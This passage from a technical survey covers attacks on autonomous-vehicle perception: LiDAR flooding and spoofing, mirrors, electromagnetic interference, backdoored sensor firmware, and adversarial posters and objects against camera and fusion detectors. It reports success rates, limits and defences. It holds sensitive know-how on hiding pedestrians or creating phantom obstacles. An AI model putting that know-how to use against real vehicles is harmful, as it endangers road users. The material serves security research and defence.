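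Pulse fingerprinting helps a LiDAR recognise its own echoes. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) examined three commercial sensors with this feature. Two of them sent pulses in pairs and varied the gap within each pair. These sensors appear to accept an echo only if the gap matches, so flooding works only when two of the attacker's pulses happen to arrive with the right gap.

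The protection from fingerprinting depends on the sensor. One of the three sensors used such a simple fingerprint that ordinary flooding still removed the points. On the other two, flooding removed at most about 20% of them. The researchers then developed an adaptive attack that uses grey-box knowledge of the scan timing to concentrate on the moments when the LiDAR is pointing towards the target. In the laboratory, it removed 100% of the points in an area 20 degrees wide on one of these two sensors and 96% on the other. Outdoors, it made Apollo's detector miss a car 12 m away in 98% of frames over 15 seconds.

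The two sensors differed more when the attack had to cover a wider area. At 60 degrees, it still removed 90% of the points on the first sensor but only 38% on the second. Fingerprinting alone therefore doesn't indicate how well a LiDAR would resist this attack.

Manufacturers introduced both features to prevent interference between LiDARs. Sato and colleagues urge them to strengthen the features for security, but this has physical limits. A more complex fingerprint needs more pulses, and doubling the number of pulses doubles the laser's average power, which may make it unsafe for eyes. If the total power is fixed, using more of it for authentication shortens the LiDAR's detection range. Nonaka and colleagues tried to design fingerprinting for security from the start in their 2026 sensor, described earlier.

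### Hiding a pedestrian at 60 km/h

Sato and colleagues found no earlier physical test of LiDAR spoofing in which the target moved faster than 5 km/h or the attacker was more than 15 m away. They tested an attack under more realistic conditions on a rented private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of the lane. An attacker at the roadside, 10 m beyond the pedestrian, aimed at the LiDAR automatically from up to 110 m away. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h.

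They assumed a straight, flat road and an attacker who knew the LiDAR's height and, if the sensor used fingerprinting, its scan timing. The table shows the results at 60 km/h for two sensors, each with a different detector.

| Distance to the pedestrian | No fingerprinting: detected without attack | No fingerprinting: attack success | Fingerprinting: detected without attack | Fingerprinting: attack success |
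|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the sensor without fingerprinting, flooding hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of scans until the car reached its braking distance of 20 m. Higher speeds did not weaken the attack. If the car takes twelve independent scans between 40 m and 20 m, as assumed earlier, these rates give a 78% chance that the pedestrian stays hidden in all of them.

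Each percentage is based on few scans. At ten scans a second, a LiDAR on a car moving at 60 km/h completes about six scans every 10 m, so four runs yield about 24. A rate of 96% would then mean 23 out of 24, and the true rate could be as low as 79% (at 95% confidence). It is probably higher, because the rates at the five lower speeds were between 97% and 100% over the same stretch.

The evidence against the fingerprinted sensor is weaker. The adaptive attack always worked beyond 40 m, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 m. Even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of scans at that distance, so there is no sign that the attack made a difference there. The twelve-scan calculation gives a chance of less than 1%. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the attacker failing to pick up the LiDAR's signal in some scans. They suggest fixes but did not test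 them.

They also created a false wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h with an older LiDAR, whose scan is predictable. Between 20 and 30 m from the wall, the scans contained an average of 1,016 false points, about five times the limit from 2020. Between 10 and 20 m, the average was still 676. The accuracy reported for Shadow-Catcher may therefore not apply to an attacker this capable.

### When software was driving

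In a separate test, the researchers attacked a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware, with the same older LiDAR. Without an attack, it stopped 7 m before an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. Under attack, it failed to detect the dummy and drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In another run at up to 15 km/h, it stopped before a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The team kept speeds low to avoid damage and because the test road was short.

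No test combined all the conditions that matter. At 60 km/h, a person was driving, so the test did not measure whether driving software would brake. When Autoware drove, the car moved slowly and its LiDAR lacked the newer protections. Autoware also detected objects by grouping neighbouring points, a simpler method than the neural networks in many current systems. Sato and colleagues consider crashes and hard braking very likely at higher speeds too, which is a reasonable prediction for a vehicle that relies on one unprotected LiDAR.

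The result is harder to extend to a robotaxi such as Waymo's, which combines several LiDARs with cameras and radars. The experiments show that an attacker can hide a pedestrian from one LiDAR at a realistic speed and distance, but not what the other sensors would detect or how the car would resolve any conflict in their data. Attacks designed to work despite sensor fusion must also fool the cameras or exploit how the system weights each sensor's data.

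Sato and colleagues argue that equipping a car with several LiDARs may not protect it much. An attacker could aim at more than one, and LiDARs on the same car often avoid scanning the same area because they would interfere with each other. But they acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have other protections. Before publishing, they informed companies that use LiDAR.

Flooding also leaves an obvious trace, a region of randomly scattered points. Software could recognise this pattern and slow the car down. That would make a collision less likely, but an attacker could still strand the car.

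### Recovering a flooded scan

A LiDAR under a jamming attack still receives the real echoes, but it loses them when its processor reduces the full waveform, a record of all the light that arrived after a pulse, to a single peak. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) recover the real echoes before this reduction.

PULSAR-Net relies on the way many modern LiDARs fire several lasers at once. The attacker's light reaches all the receivers together, so the same pulses appear in every waveform. Real echoes arrive at different times, because each laser hits something at a different distance. A neural network identifies the attacker's pulses and removes them, and the sensor then uses the strongest remaining peak. In simulated attacks, this restored 83% to 90% of points to within half a metre of their true distance. Subtracting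 the average waveform instead restored fewer than half of the points.

The researchers also tested the method on a real LiDAR they had developed with a manufacturer. In stationary tests, PULSAR-Net recovered 92% of the vehicles that the attack had erased, compared with 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h. Three detectors performed about as well on the recovered scans from the stationary tests as on scans without an attack, or better. The driving tests lack this comparison because the researchers could not reliably repeat the same drive without the attack.

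This is a stronger response than raising an alarm, since the car can keep detecting objects during the attack. However, it requires a LiDAR that gives access to its waveforms, which sensors normally discard. The network processed about 32 scans a second, but it ran on a high-end graphics card, which would compete for power and space in a car. The real-world tests used a known flooding attack, not one designed to defeat PULSAR-Net.

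### Regions that detectors depend on

An attacker may not need to remove a whole object. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) studied which parts of a car or pedestrian most influence a detector. It divided the LiDAR's view into frustums, narrow wedges of space that widen with distance. On average across thousands of recorded scenes, a few regions, mostly near the object's edges, accounted for much of the influence.

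Starting with the most influential wedges reduced recall by more than 15 percentage points while disturbing 25% to 50% fewer wedges than an existing method. In one test, this order hid all the cars after 30 wedges, compared with 50 for a random order. The influential regions were similar enough across two detectors and two datasets that a substitute model could help an attacker.

The adaptive attack on fingerprinted sensors weakens as it covers a wider angle. On the more resistant sensor, it removed 96% of the points over 20 degrees but only 47% over 50 degrees. If an attacker could hide an object by removing points in fewer directions, fingerprinting might protect less than tests on whole objects suggest.

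This is only a possibility so far, because You et al. changed recorded scans and did not attack a physical sensor. They assumed that the attacker could select individual wedges and, in the main version, see the detector's confidence scores. Developers can use the same analysis to find detectors that depend too heavily on a few regions.

### Attacks that need no laser

Other attacks on LiDAR detection require different access and bypass some of the defences against lasers. The table compares those attacks that researchers have tested on a moving vehicle.

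| Attack | What the attacker needs | Most realistic test | Defences aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed laser pulses | Line of sight; a predictable scan | Automated vehicle stopped for a false wall at up to 15 km/h | Timing randomisation; shadow and history checks |
| Laser flooding | Line of sight; scan timing for most fingerprinted sensors | Pedestrian hidden at 60 km/h; automated vehicle hit a dummy at up to 5 km/h | Fingerprinting; waveform recovery |
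| Mirrors | Access to the roadside beforehand | Automated vehicle stopped for phantom obstacles at 8 km/h | Thermal cameras; comparison with other sensors |
| Electromagnetic interference | A position within about 4 m; the same LiDAR model for preparation | Object hidden from a LiDAR on a moving car | Shielding and filtering |
| Compromised sensor software | Earlier access to the LiDAR's software | Automated vehicle hit a traffic barrel | Checks on the integrity of the software |

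A mirror redirects the LiDAR's own pulses. If a pulse travels a distance d₁ to the mirror and another d₂ to a wall, and returns the same way, the sensor assumes a straight path and records a point at

d = d₁ + d₂

If a mirror 10 m from the LiDAR reflects its pulses onto a wall 6 m from the mirror, a phantom wall appears 16 m away in the direction of the mirror. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting the pulses that would have hit it. Fingerprinting the pulses should not help in either case, because the light comes from the LiDAR itself.

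In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested phantom obstacles on a vehicle controlled by Autoware. The vehicle stopped for the phantom in every successful attack, and braked sharply when the phantom appeared only at close range. The tests took place in clear, dry weather with one type of LiDAR. A thermal camera showed no heat difference where the phantom appeared to be, and in the removal scenario it showed the mirror as a cool patch on the warm road. The camera would be less useful in hot weather or for small, distant mirrors, and the researchers did not connect it to the vehicle's driving software.

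Specially shaped objects can cause the detector to make mistakes even though the LiDAR measures them correctly. Hau and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which such an object, placed above a car, hid the car from detectors 80% of the time. Protections inside the sensor cannot prevent this. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* found in 2025 that some detectors resist such objects better than others.

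Electromagnetic interference disturbs the LiDAR's electronics. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested it on five commercial sensors and were able to distort distances, remove points or add false ones. They could also shut down some sensors by making the internal monitoring system detect a nonexistent fault, after which the LiDAR stays off until someone restarts it.

In tests with a moving car, the interference hid the attacker's car from the detector in 87.2% of 500 frames when the attacker drove close to the target. From the roadside, the attack succeeded in 83.5% of 200 frames as the target turned. It needs little aiming, but its range in these tests was about 4 m, compared with 110 m for the laser attack. The short range makes it more plausible in slow traffic or at a red light than against a car approaching at speed. Jin and colleagues did not test commercial automated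 vehicles. They recommend stricter standards for resistance to interference, along with better shielding and filtering, which would make sensors more complex and expensive.

An attacker who controls the LiDAR's software can change the scan before any other part of the car receives it. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) put dormant malicious code into a LiDAR and activated it with a coded light signal. The manufacturer, Ouster, helped them install the code in a closed test environment, so the study measures the damage after a compromise but not how easily an attacker could achieve one. They suggest a dishonest supplier, a hijacked software update or poorly protected maintenance access as possible routes.

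Researchers tested the code on an automated vehicle running unmodified production software, activating it from about 30 m away. In one test, the code made the vehicle perform an emergency stop. In another, it caused false detections of people, which made the vehicle abandon its mission. In a third, it erased a traffic barrel from the scan and the vehicle hit the barrel, even though the cameras were working normally.

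Checks on the finished scan are poorly suited to detecting this attack, because the malicious code can give a false person a realistic number of points and a correctly placed shadow, which are features that other defences check. Hallyburton and Pajic therefore recommend verifying the software itself, both when the LiDAR starts and while it runs. Digital signatures are useful but insufficient, because code inserted before the manufacturer signs the software also receives a valid signature. Independent software audits could catch some of these cases. Accidental activation may also expose the code, since ambient light occasionally triggered it during the outdoor tests.

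## Camera-based 3D detection and sensor fusion

A second sensor helps only if the software handles disagreements between sensors well, as Hallyburton and Pajic's traffic-barrel test showed, and only if an attacker can't fool both. Cameras are usually cheaper to fool than LiDARs, and some 3D detectors use only cameras.

### From several images to one map

A planner needs the positions of objects on the ground, but a car's cameras provide only separate images. Detectors such as BEVDet and BEVFormer therefore convert the images into a bird's-eye view, a grid of the ground around the car seen from above, and locate objects in it. The cells are typically half a metre to a metre wide.

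A neural network turns each image into features, sets of numbers that describe what each small region seems to contain. A region's position in the image gives its direction but not its distance, so its features could belong to any grid cell along a line leading away from the camera. BEVDet and BEVDet4D estimate depth across the image and use it to place the features in the grid. BEVFormer instead starts from each grid cell, calculates where that patch of ground would appear in the images, and collects the features found there. It needs no explicit depth estimate, but it still has to learn which cell along the line contains the object.

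An error in the implied depth moves the object along this line, which changes its sideways position as well as its distance. For a feature u pixels to the right of the image centre, at depth Z, the sideways offset is

X = Z u / f

In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 30 m ahead and 3.5 m to the right, in the next lane, appears 117 pixels from the centre of the image. If an attack halves the car's estimated depth to 15 m, its estimated lateral offset also halves, to 1.75 m. If lanes are 3.5 m wide, the middle of the car then appears to be on the lane marking, and the victim may brake for a vehicle that seems to be cutting in.

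A single image is also ambiguous about whether a pattern lies flat or stands upright. From a camera 1.5 m above the road, a sheet lying on the road from 7 m to 11 m ahead covers the same rows of the image as an upright panel about 0.55 m tall placed 7 m ahead.

### Ghost vehicles from a road poster

In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) created ghost vehicles with AdvRoad, a flat 2 m by 4 m poster that looks like road surface. They had white-box access to six camera-only detectors (BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer, each with two backbones). For the main test, they took 1,000 frames from nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, and digitally inserted posters 7 to 10 m from the car at two positions per frame. An attack succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 m of the poster's centre. The table also includes an older, more conspicuous type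 of poster.

| Detector and backbone | No poster | Photo of a vehicle | AdvRoad | Conspicuous poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 1.5% | 30.4% | 62.6% | 91.0% |
| BEVDet, Swin-Tiny | 1.2% | 25.7% | 60.2% | 91.8% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 1.2% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 86.9% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-Tiny | 1.2% | 23.4% | 39.1% | 92.7% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 82.6% |
| BEVFormer, Swin-Tiny | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 83.9% |

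On one version of BEVDet4D, a photograph of a vehicle was nearly as effective as AdvRoad, so an attacker who didn't mind being noticed would need no knowledge of the model. The study counted detections with a confidence as low as 0.1, and software that ignores such weak detections would report fewer ghost objects.

The AdvRoad success rates assume that the attacker tailors each poster to the scene. Untailored posters succeeded only 23.4% of the time against the first BEVDet model. Success rates were often even lower against models unknown to the attacker. In the worst case, posters made for BEVFormer succeeded 2.4% of the time against a BEVDet-type model, barely above the rate with no poster. Wang and colleagues suggest that detectors with and without explicit depth estimation may respond to different features.

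AdvRoad's poster is harder to defend against than a conspicuous one because it looks like a road. After the researchers briefly retrained the detectors on examples of each attack, the conspicuous poster worked less than 2% of the time, but AdvRoad still worked about 20%.

For a physical test, the researchers printed a poster on banner fabric and trained their own detector for their camera. The poster produced a ghost in 49.4% of trials in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. They did not test whether a car would brake, or how the poster performs in rain or at night, when they expect it to perform poorly.

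The threat also depends on the car's speed. In a test on KITTI recordings, the attack worked best at 9 to 10 m and weakened farther away. At 60 km/h, a car goes from 10 m to 7 m from the poster in 0.18 seconds, or about two frames at ten frames a second, and a tracker would probably ignore such a brief detection. At 20 km/h, the same stretch takes about five frames, so the poster is mainly a threat to slow or stationary cars.

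### Early, feature-level and late fusion

A LiDAR pointed at the poster would measure a flat road, so sensor fusion seems the obvious remedy. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three types of fusion by the stage at which the data are combined.

Early fusion, also called data-level fusion, uses one sensor to add information to the input from another. For example, the software can label each LiDAR point with what the camera shows at that position. In a related design, the software first detects objects in the camera image and then examines only the LiDAR points in those directions, so it misses any object that it doesn't detect in the image.

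Feature-level fusion extracts features from each sensor separately, merges them, often in a bird's-eye-view grid, and then makes one set of detections. Most recent research models work this way. Khan and colleagues use "early fusion" for this design as well, so readers may not be able to tell from the label alone where the merging happens.

Late fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor and then combines the lists of objects. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) found this design in Apollo and Autoware. They note that fixed rules for combining the lists are easier to inspect than a neural network and allow explicit safety measures.

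### Which attack each rule favours

Suppose a camera detector and a LiDAR detector make independent errors. The camera detector misses 10% of pedestrians and falsely reports one in 2% of empty scenes, while the LiDAR detector misses 5% and falsely reports one in 1%. Each detector reports pedestrians with a fixed confidence, 0.8 for the camera and 0.9 for LiDAR. A late-fusion system could accept a pedestrian if either detector reports one, or only if both do. It could also accept a pedestrian when a weighted sum of the confidences is at least 0.5, for example with weights of 0.7 for LiDAR and 0.3 for the camera.

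| | Either sensor | Both sensors | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians, no attack | 0.5% | 14.5% | 5% |
| Ghosts, no attack | 3% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Attacker hides a pedestrian from the camera | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Attacker hides a pedestrian from LiDAR | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Attacker creates a ghost in the camera data | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Attacker creates a ghost in the LiDAR data | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |

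(The four attack rows assume that the other sensor works correctly.)

If a fusion system accepts a detection from either sensor, an attacker can cause needless braking with one false detection, but must fool both sensors to hide a pedestrian. Requiring both sensors to agree makes needless braking harder to cause and pedestrians easier to hide. It also makes the system miss far more pedestrians when nobody is attacking.

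With these numbers, the LiDAR alone determines the result of the weighted rule. A LiDAR detection contributes 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, which is above the 0.5 threshold, while a camera detection contributes only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. An attacker who controls the LiDAR data can therefore both hide pedestrians and create ghosts. With equal weights, neither sensor reaches 0.5 alone, so the rule becomes the same as requiring both sensors to detect the object.

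In feature-level fusion, the network learns how much to rely on each sensor, and the balance may differ between objects. There is no explicit rule to inspect, so researchers have to test which attacks the fusion makes easier.

### Attacks that fusion absorbs

Fusion stops some attacks. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2020 attack that imitates a partly hidden car, using recorded scenes and ignoring what the camera showed. Three of the four fusion detectors generally detected the fake car less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNET, was much more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

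A fusion model can resist an attack for reasons other than its second sensor. Cheng and colleagues placed adversarial patches on the road to hide nearby objects from detectors. The patches had virtually no effect on four of six camera-LiDAR models, or on BEVFormer, which doesn't use LiDAR. For all five of these models, the image regions that mattered most were on the objects themselves, so a patch on the road had little influence.

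The other two models, both called BEVFusion, were sensitive to the whole image. Their mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.824 to 0.353 for one and from 0.886 to 0.553 for the other. For pedestrians, the first model's precision fell from 0.990 to 0.242, although the LiDAR data were intact. The researchers designed these patches for a car standing still at a known location, such as a junction.

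### False points in line with a real car

Hallyburton and colleagues also designed a LiDAR attack that is hard to detect with a single camera. A car in an image could be at any distance within the frustum that extends from the camera through the car's outline. The frustum attack puts false LiDAR points inside this frustum, in front of or behind the real car. Because the image does contain a car in that direction, the camera and LiDAR data appear consistent.

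In one recorded scene, a car 25 m away had 238 LiDAR points. When the researchers added 20 randomly arranged points about 7 m behind it, a fusion detector reported the car at the false position. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is but nothing about the detector.

The researchers simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven detectors, including the four fusion models. For real cars between 15 and 40 m away, an attack could create a ghost in nearly every case. However, they counted a case as vulnerable if at least one combination of distance and number of points worked. An attacker in traffic would have to choose a combination that works without seeing the detector's output.

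Existing LiDAR defences did not help much, because a ghost directly behind a car is already in that car's shadow. More than 99% of the successful attacks on fusion models passed the 2020 check for laser light travelling through an object. The researchers' own reimplementation of Shadow-Catcher missed between 58% and 91% of these attacks and wrongly rejected most real objects. The researchers think it did worse than in the original study partly because that study used correct, hand-labelled boxes, which a car on the road doesn't have.

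The attack also works over several frames. In one example, researchers added ten clusters of points over two seconds. A tracker accepted eight of the resulting detections and predicted a collision about a second later. In another, five frames were enough to make the car ahead seem to accelerate away, which could cause adaptive cruise control to speed up. Apollo, which uses late fusion, responded to a ghost object with emergency braking. But the researchers altered recorded data and then replayed Apollo's commands in a simulator, so this was not a closed-loop test.

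In the physical demonstration, a laser moved false points back and forth behind a real car, but the laser and the victim's LiDAR were both stationary. Sato and colleagues have since shown that an attacker can aim at a LiDAR travelling at 60 km/h, though they did not try to keep false points in line with another vehicle.

### One object that deceives both sensors

An object's shape affects both its image and its LiDAR points. Cao and colleagues used this to design traffic cones, benches and toy cars that both the camera and LiDAR detectors in a late-fusion system would miss. They counted an attack as successful only if neither detector reported the object. This is a strict test, because no rule for combining the detectors' outputs can recover an object that both missed.

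The white-box attack succeeded in at least 91% of 100 KITTI scenes for every combination of object and detectors, with the objects digitally inserted 7 m ahead. A version of the cone optimised for different positions worked more than 95% of the time at distances up to 35 m, which is well beyond the braking distance from 60 km/h. In 100 simulated runs, a car controlled by Apollo hit the adversarial cone every time and never hit a normal one. Hitting a light plastic cone would do little damage, so the harm depends on what the object is made of or conceals.

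The physical evidence is less complete. In tests from a real vehicle, a LiDAR detector found a specially shaped 75 cm cube in 1 of 108 frames and a normal cube in 84 of 99. The researchers then lost access to the vehicle and tested the camera and LiDAR together on a 1:6.67 scale model road. Both detectors missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions, and at 17 of 20 with a LiDAR detector they had not designed the cone to fool.

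Many newer detectors also use earlier frames, so they may retain evidence of an object that fools them at only one moment. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed a traffic cone to keep fooling detectors across frames. They attacked two feature-level fusion models, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, and the camera-only BEVFormer, with white-box access to each. The attack changes the cone's colours and, for the fusion models, also alters parts of its shape by up to 10 cm.

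They inserted the cone digitally into nuScenes recordings, 6.5 m ahead of the car, and calculated how it would appear in each image and LiDAR scan. An attack counted as successful if it lowered the detector's score for the cone from 0.3 or more to below 0.3. The success rate was 100% against DeepInteraction, 85% against BEVFormer and 81% against BEVFusion. An adapted version of Cao and colleagues' method, which changed only the cone's shape, achieved 73%, 42% and 3%. BEVFormer's result also depended on earlier frames. With the same altered cone in the current image, the success rate was 71% when those frames contained a normal cone and 86% when they contained the altered one.

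Cui and colleagues did not build the cone or test it beyond 10 m. BEVFormer's average score for the cone was 0.07 at 6.5 m but 0.60 at 10 m. A car using BEVFormer would usually detect the cone at 10 m, early enough to stop from about 43 km/h with hard braking. The two fusion models' scores for the cone were still low at 10 m. The main results cover only the 181 of 450 test positions at which all three detectors recognised the normal cone.

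### When one sensor is enough

*AdvMTO* also directly tests how much each sensor matters. The researchers gave the detector camera data, LiDAR data or both from the altered cone, and took any remaining data from the normal cone.

| Altered data | DeepInteraction: attack success | BEVFusion: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 100% | 24% |
| LiDAR only | 28% | 64% |
| Both | 100% | 82% |

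An attacker can hide this traffic cone from DeepInteraction without deceiving the LiDAR. The model missed the cone even though the LiDAR data correctly showed a normal cone in every case. BEVFusion relied more on LiDAR, so an attacker would do best to deceive both the camera and the LiDAR.

Cheng and colleagues had already found that camera-only attacks could defeat fusion, because the manipulated camera features contaminated the merged ones. They attached patches to target objects in nuScenes images and left the LiDAR data unchanged. Across six fusion models, the target's average detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, an average reduction of 79%, while the detection of other objects hardly changed. The reduction was 90% for the camera-only BEVFormer, so adding LiDAR gave only slight protection.

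The two studies got different results for BEVFusion. The patch reduced its target's score by 69%, but altering the camera image of the cone hid the cone in only 24% of cases. The studies also used different objects, sizes of change and measures of success. A model may therefore rely mainly on LiDAR for one object and be easy to mislead through the camera for another.

Cheng and colleagues tested their patch only partly in the physical world. They photographed pedestrians and a printed patch on a closed road, then substituted these photographs for the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames. The LiDAR data came from the original recording, which had pedestrians in similar positions, so no LiDAR scanned the photographed scene. No vehicle was driving during the test. The patch reduced the average pedestrian score from 0.672 to 0.217.

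### The combined infrared and LiDAR attack

Khan and colleagues simulated an attack with two coordinated signals by editing recorded data to add a false pedestrian. In a real attack, an infrared laser would create a pattern in the camera image while false LiDAR points appeared at the same place. The attacker must know roughly how the two sensors are aligned and must synchronise the signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. At 60 km/h, a car moves 0.8 m in 50 milliseconds.

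The researchers acknowledge that car cameras usually have filters against infrared light, that a strong laser may saturate the image instead of creating a recognisable shape, and that distance and weather would weaken the beam.

They also call their detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, although their own survey lists it as a LiDAR detector and the standard version doesn't use camera images. If they used that version, the false points alone produced the detection, and the picture of the pedestrian had no effect. The single example they show is therefore weak evidence about fusion. Whether anyone could produce both signals on a road is a separate question.

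### Radar as a third sensor

Radar makes a consistent deception harder because it measures speed directly. An object approaching at speed v shifts the frequency F of the returning wave by

Δf = 2 v F / c

A false radar echo needs a frequency shift that matches the rate at which its distance changes. For a 77 GHz automotive radar and a closing speed of 60 km/h, that shift is about 8.6 kHz. A poster on the road or a cluster of false LiDAR points produces no matching radar echo.

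Radar is less useful for confirming that a stationary object is real. Driver-assistance systems have often given little weight to stationary echoes because bridges, signs and manhole covers produce so many. A plastic cone also reflects radio waves poorly. Cao and colleagues thought a separate emergency braking system with radar or ultrasound might not prevent a collision with their object, citing a study in which such systems in popular cars failed to avoid 60% of crashes.

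Radar can also be attacked. According to Khan and colleagues' survey, researchers have used radio signals to create phantom obstacles, make real vehicles disappear and change their apparent speed. Others have used metal foil or engineered tags to change what the radar receives. The survey also describes a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues in which adversarial objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar simultaneously, so adding radar to the other two sensors doesn't rule out an attack with a single kind of object. That attack required white-box knowledge.

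### What each added sensor demands of an attacker

If a car accepts an object when at least k of its n sensors report it, an attacker has to deceive k sensors to create a ghost object and n − k + 1 to hide a real one. With a camera and a LiDAR and k = 1, creating a ghost takes one sensor and hiding an object takes both. If the car adds radar and requires two reports, each attack takes two sensors. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so adding a sensor makes hiding harder if k stays the same and creating harder if k rises by one.

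An attacker does not always need a separate tool for each sensor. Cao and colleagues' cone deceives two sensors with one object, and the frustum attack uses a real car to supply the camera evidence.

| Sensor added | What the attacker now also needs | When the attacker can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR, to a camera system | False points that match the image, or a shape that LiDAR detection also misses | The fusion model follows the camera, as DeepInteraction did for the cone |
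| Camera, to a LiDAR system | An image that matches the false or missing points | A real object already lies in the right direction |
| Radar, to both | Radio echoes with a consistent distance and speed, or materials that alter the echo | The software gives radar little weight for that kind of object |

Lighting and weather can also make one sensor dominant. A camera contributes little in darkness, so a system that adjusts how much weight it gives each sensor must rely more on LiDAR and radar. In heavy fog, it may have to rely mainly on radar. An attacker who can wait for such conditions may need to deceive only the sensor that still works well. None of these studies measured how weather changes a fusion model's dependence on each sensor during an attack.

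## Scene completion and occupancy: errors in space the sensors cannot see

Sensor fusion compares several measurements of the same object, but behind a parked van there may be no measurements to compare. An occupancy model still labels every cube of space there. If an attacker can make one of those labels wrong, no sensor reading contradicts it.

### From pixels and points to labelled cubes

*Semantic Causality-Aware Vision-Based 3D Occupancy Prediction* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual camera pipeline, which starts like BEVDet's. For each small region of an image, a network estimates the probability that the region lies at each of many distances. If the network assigns 70% to 20 m and 30% to 22 m, the software places the region's features at both distances, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3. The camera's focal length, position and orientation determine which cubes those two points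 fall into. A second network then passes information between neighbouring cubes and gives each cube a probability for every class, including "empty".

A LiDAR model can skip depth estimation because its points already have positions. *RELIOCC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the output is the same for cameras and LiDAR.

Most of the features end up on visible surfaces. Chen and colleagues note that placing features by depth passes little information to hidden regions, so the network relies heavily on learned patterns there. One such pattern is that a car usually extends several metres forward from its visible rear.

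The training labels also contain errors. They come from merged LiDAR scans, in which a moving vehicle can leave a trail of filled cubes. *Can we Trust Unreliable Voxels?* (2026) treats these trails as one of two main kinds of label noise.

### What a wrong cube can do

A cube wrongly marked as filled can block the car's path and make it brake or swerve, while one wrongly marked as free can make a path through something solid appear clear. LiDAR can partly check the cubes in view, since an echo from a cube shows that something is there and a pulse that passes through suggests that it is empty. It cannot check a hidden cube this way until the car has moved far enough to see it.

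The car may see the space behind the van too late to stop. At 30 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 5 m to stop. If a child is standing in that space and comes into view when the car is 4 m away, the car hits the child at about 13 km/h even if it brakes immediately.

Because the model infers the hidden space from what is visible, an attacker might not need to touch that space. A misleading object at the edge of the van could in principle change the model's estimate of what is behind the van. This is a hypothesis, and the harm would depend on the planner. A planner that slows down near any unobserved space relies less on the model's estimate than one that drives through every cube labelled free. A cautious planner would need a model that distinguishes unobserved space from free space, and *VoxSAOR* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on such models.

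### How a pedestrian can vanish from a good score

Occ3D, a standard benchmark for driving, covers 40 m in each horizontal direction and heights from −1 m to 5.4 m, in cubes of 0.4 m. That makes 80 / 0.4 = 200 cubes along each side and 6.4 / 0.4 = 16 in height:

200 × 200 × 16 = 640,000 cubes

A pedestrian two cubes wide, two deep and five high fills 20 cubes, or 0.003% of the total. A model that labels all 20 as empty and every other cube correctly is 99.997% accurate.

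Researchers therefore use a stricter score, intersection over union (IoU). For any class, it divides the cubes that the model labels correctly by all the cubes that either the model or the true labels assign to that class:

IoU = correct / (correct + false + missed)

Plain IoU treats all filled cubes as one class, so it ignores the empty cubes that the model gets right. It still barely drops when the model misses a person. If a scene has 30,000 filled cubes, missing the 20 that a person fills lowers IoU by less than 0.1 percentage points.

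Mean IoU (mIoU) averages the scores of all classes, so pedestrians count as much as roads. But researchers normally calculate each class's score over the whole test set, where one missing pedestrian among thousands makes little difference. Occ3D's mIoU averages 17 classes, so missing every pedestrian would lower it by only a seventeenth of the pedestrian score.

In published results, the score for people has little effect on mIoU, the average over classes. Duan and colleagues tested models on SemanticKITTI, a benchmark that divides space into 0.2 m cubes, with people making up 0.07% of the filled cubes. Their best model had an IoU of 48.0% and an mIoU of 18.6%, but scored only 3.9% for people. If that 3.9% fell to zero, the mIoU over 19 classes would drop by 0.2 points, half the improvement the paper reports for this model. In another comparison in the paper, mIoU rose from 16.6% to 17.1%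 while the score for motorcyclists fell from 0.4% to zero.

Some benchmarks do not score hidden space. *AdaOcc* (2026) uses an indoor benchmark that scores only the region visible to the camera, so a model could get everything behind a sofa wrong without losing points.

A security test needs measures tied to individual people and to the car's path. The table suggests four.

| Measure | What it would reveal |
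|---|---|
| Share of pedestrians with at least half of their cubes marked as filled, whatever the class | People who vanish, rather than people with the wrong label |
| Longest run of frames in which a pedestrian fails that test | Gaps long enough to delay braking |
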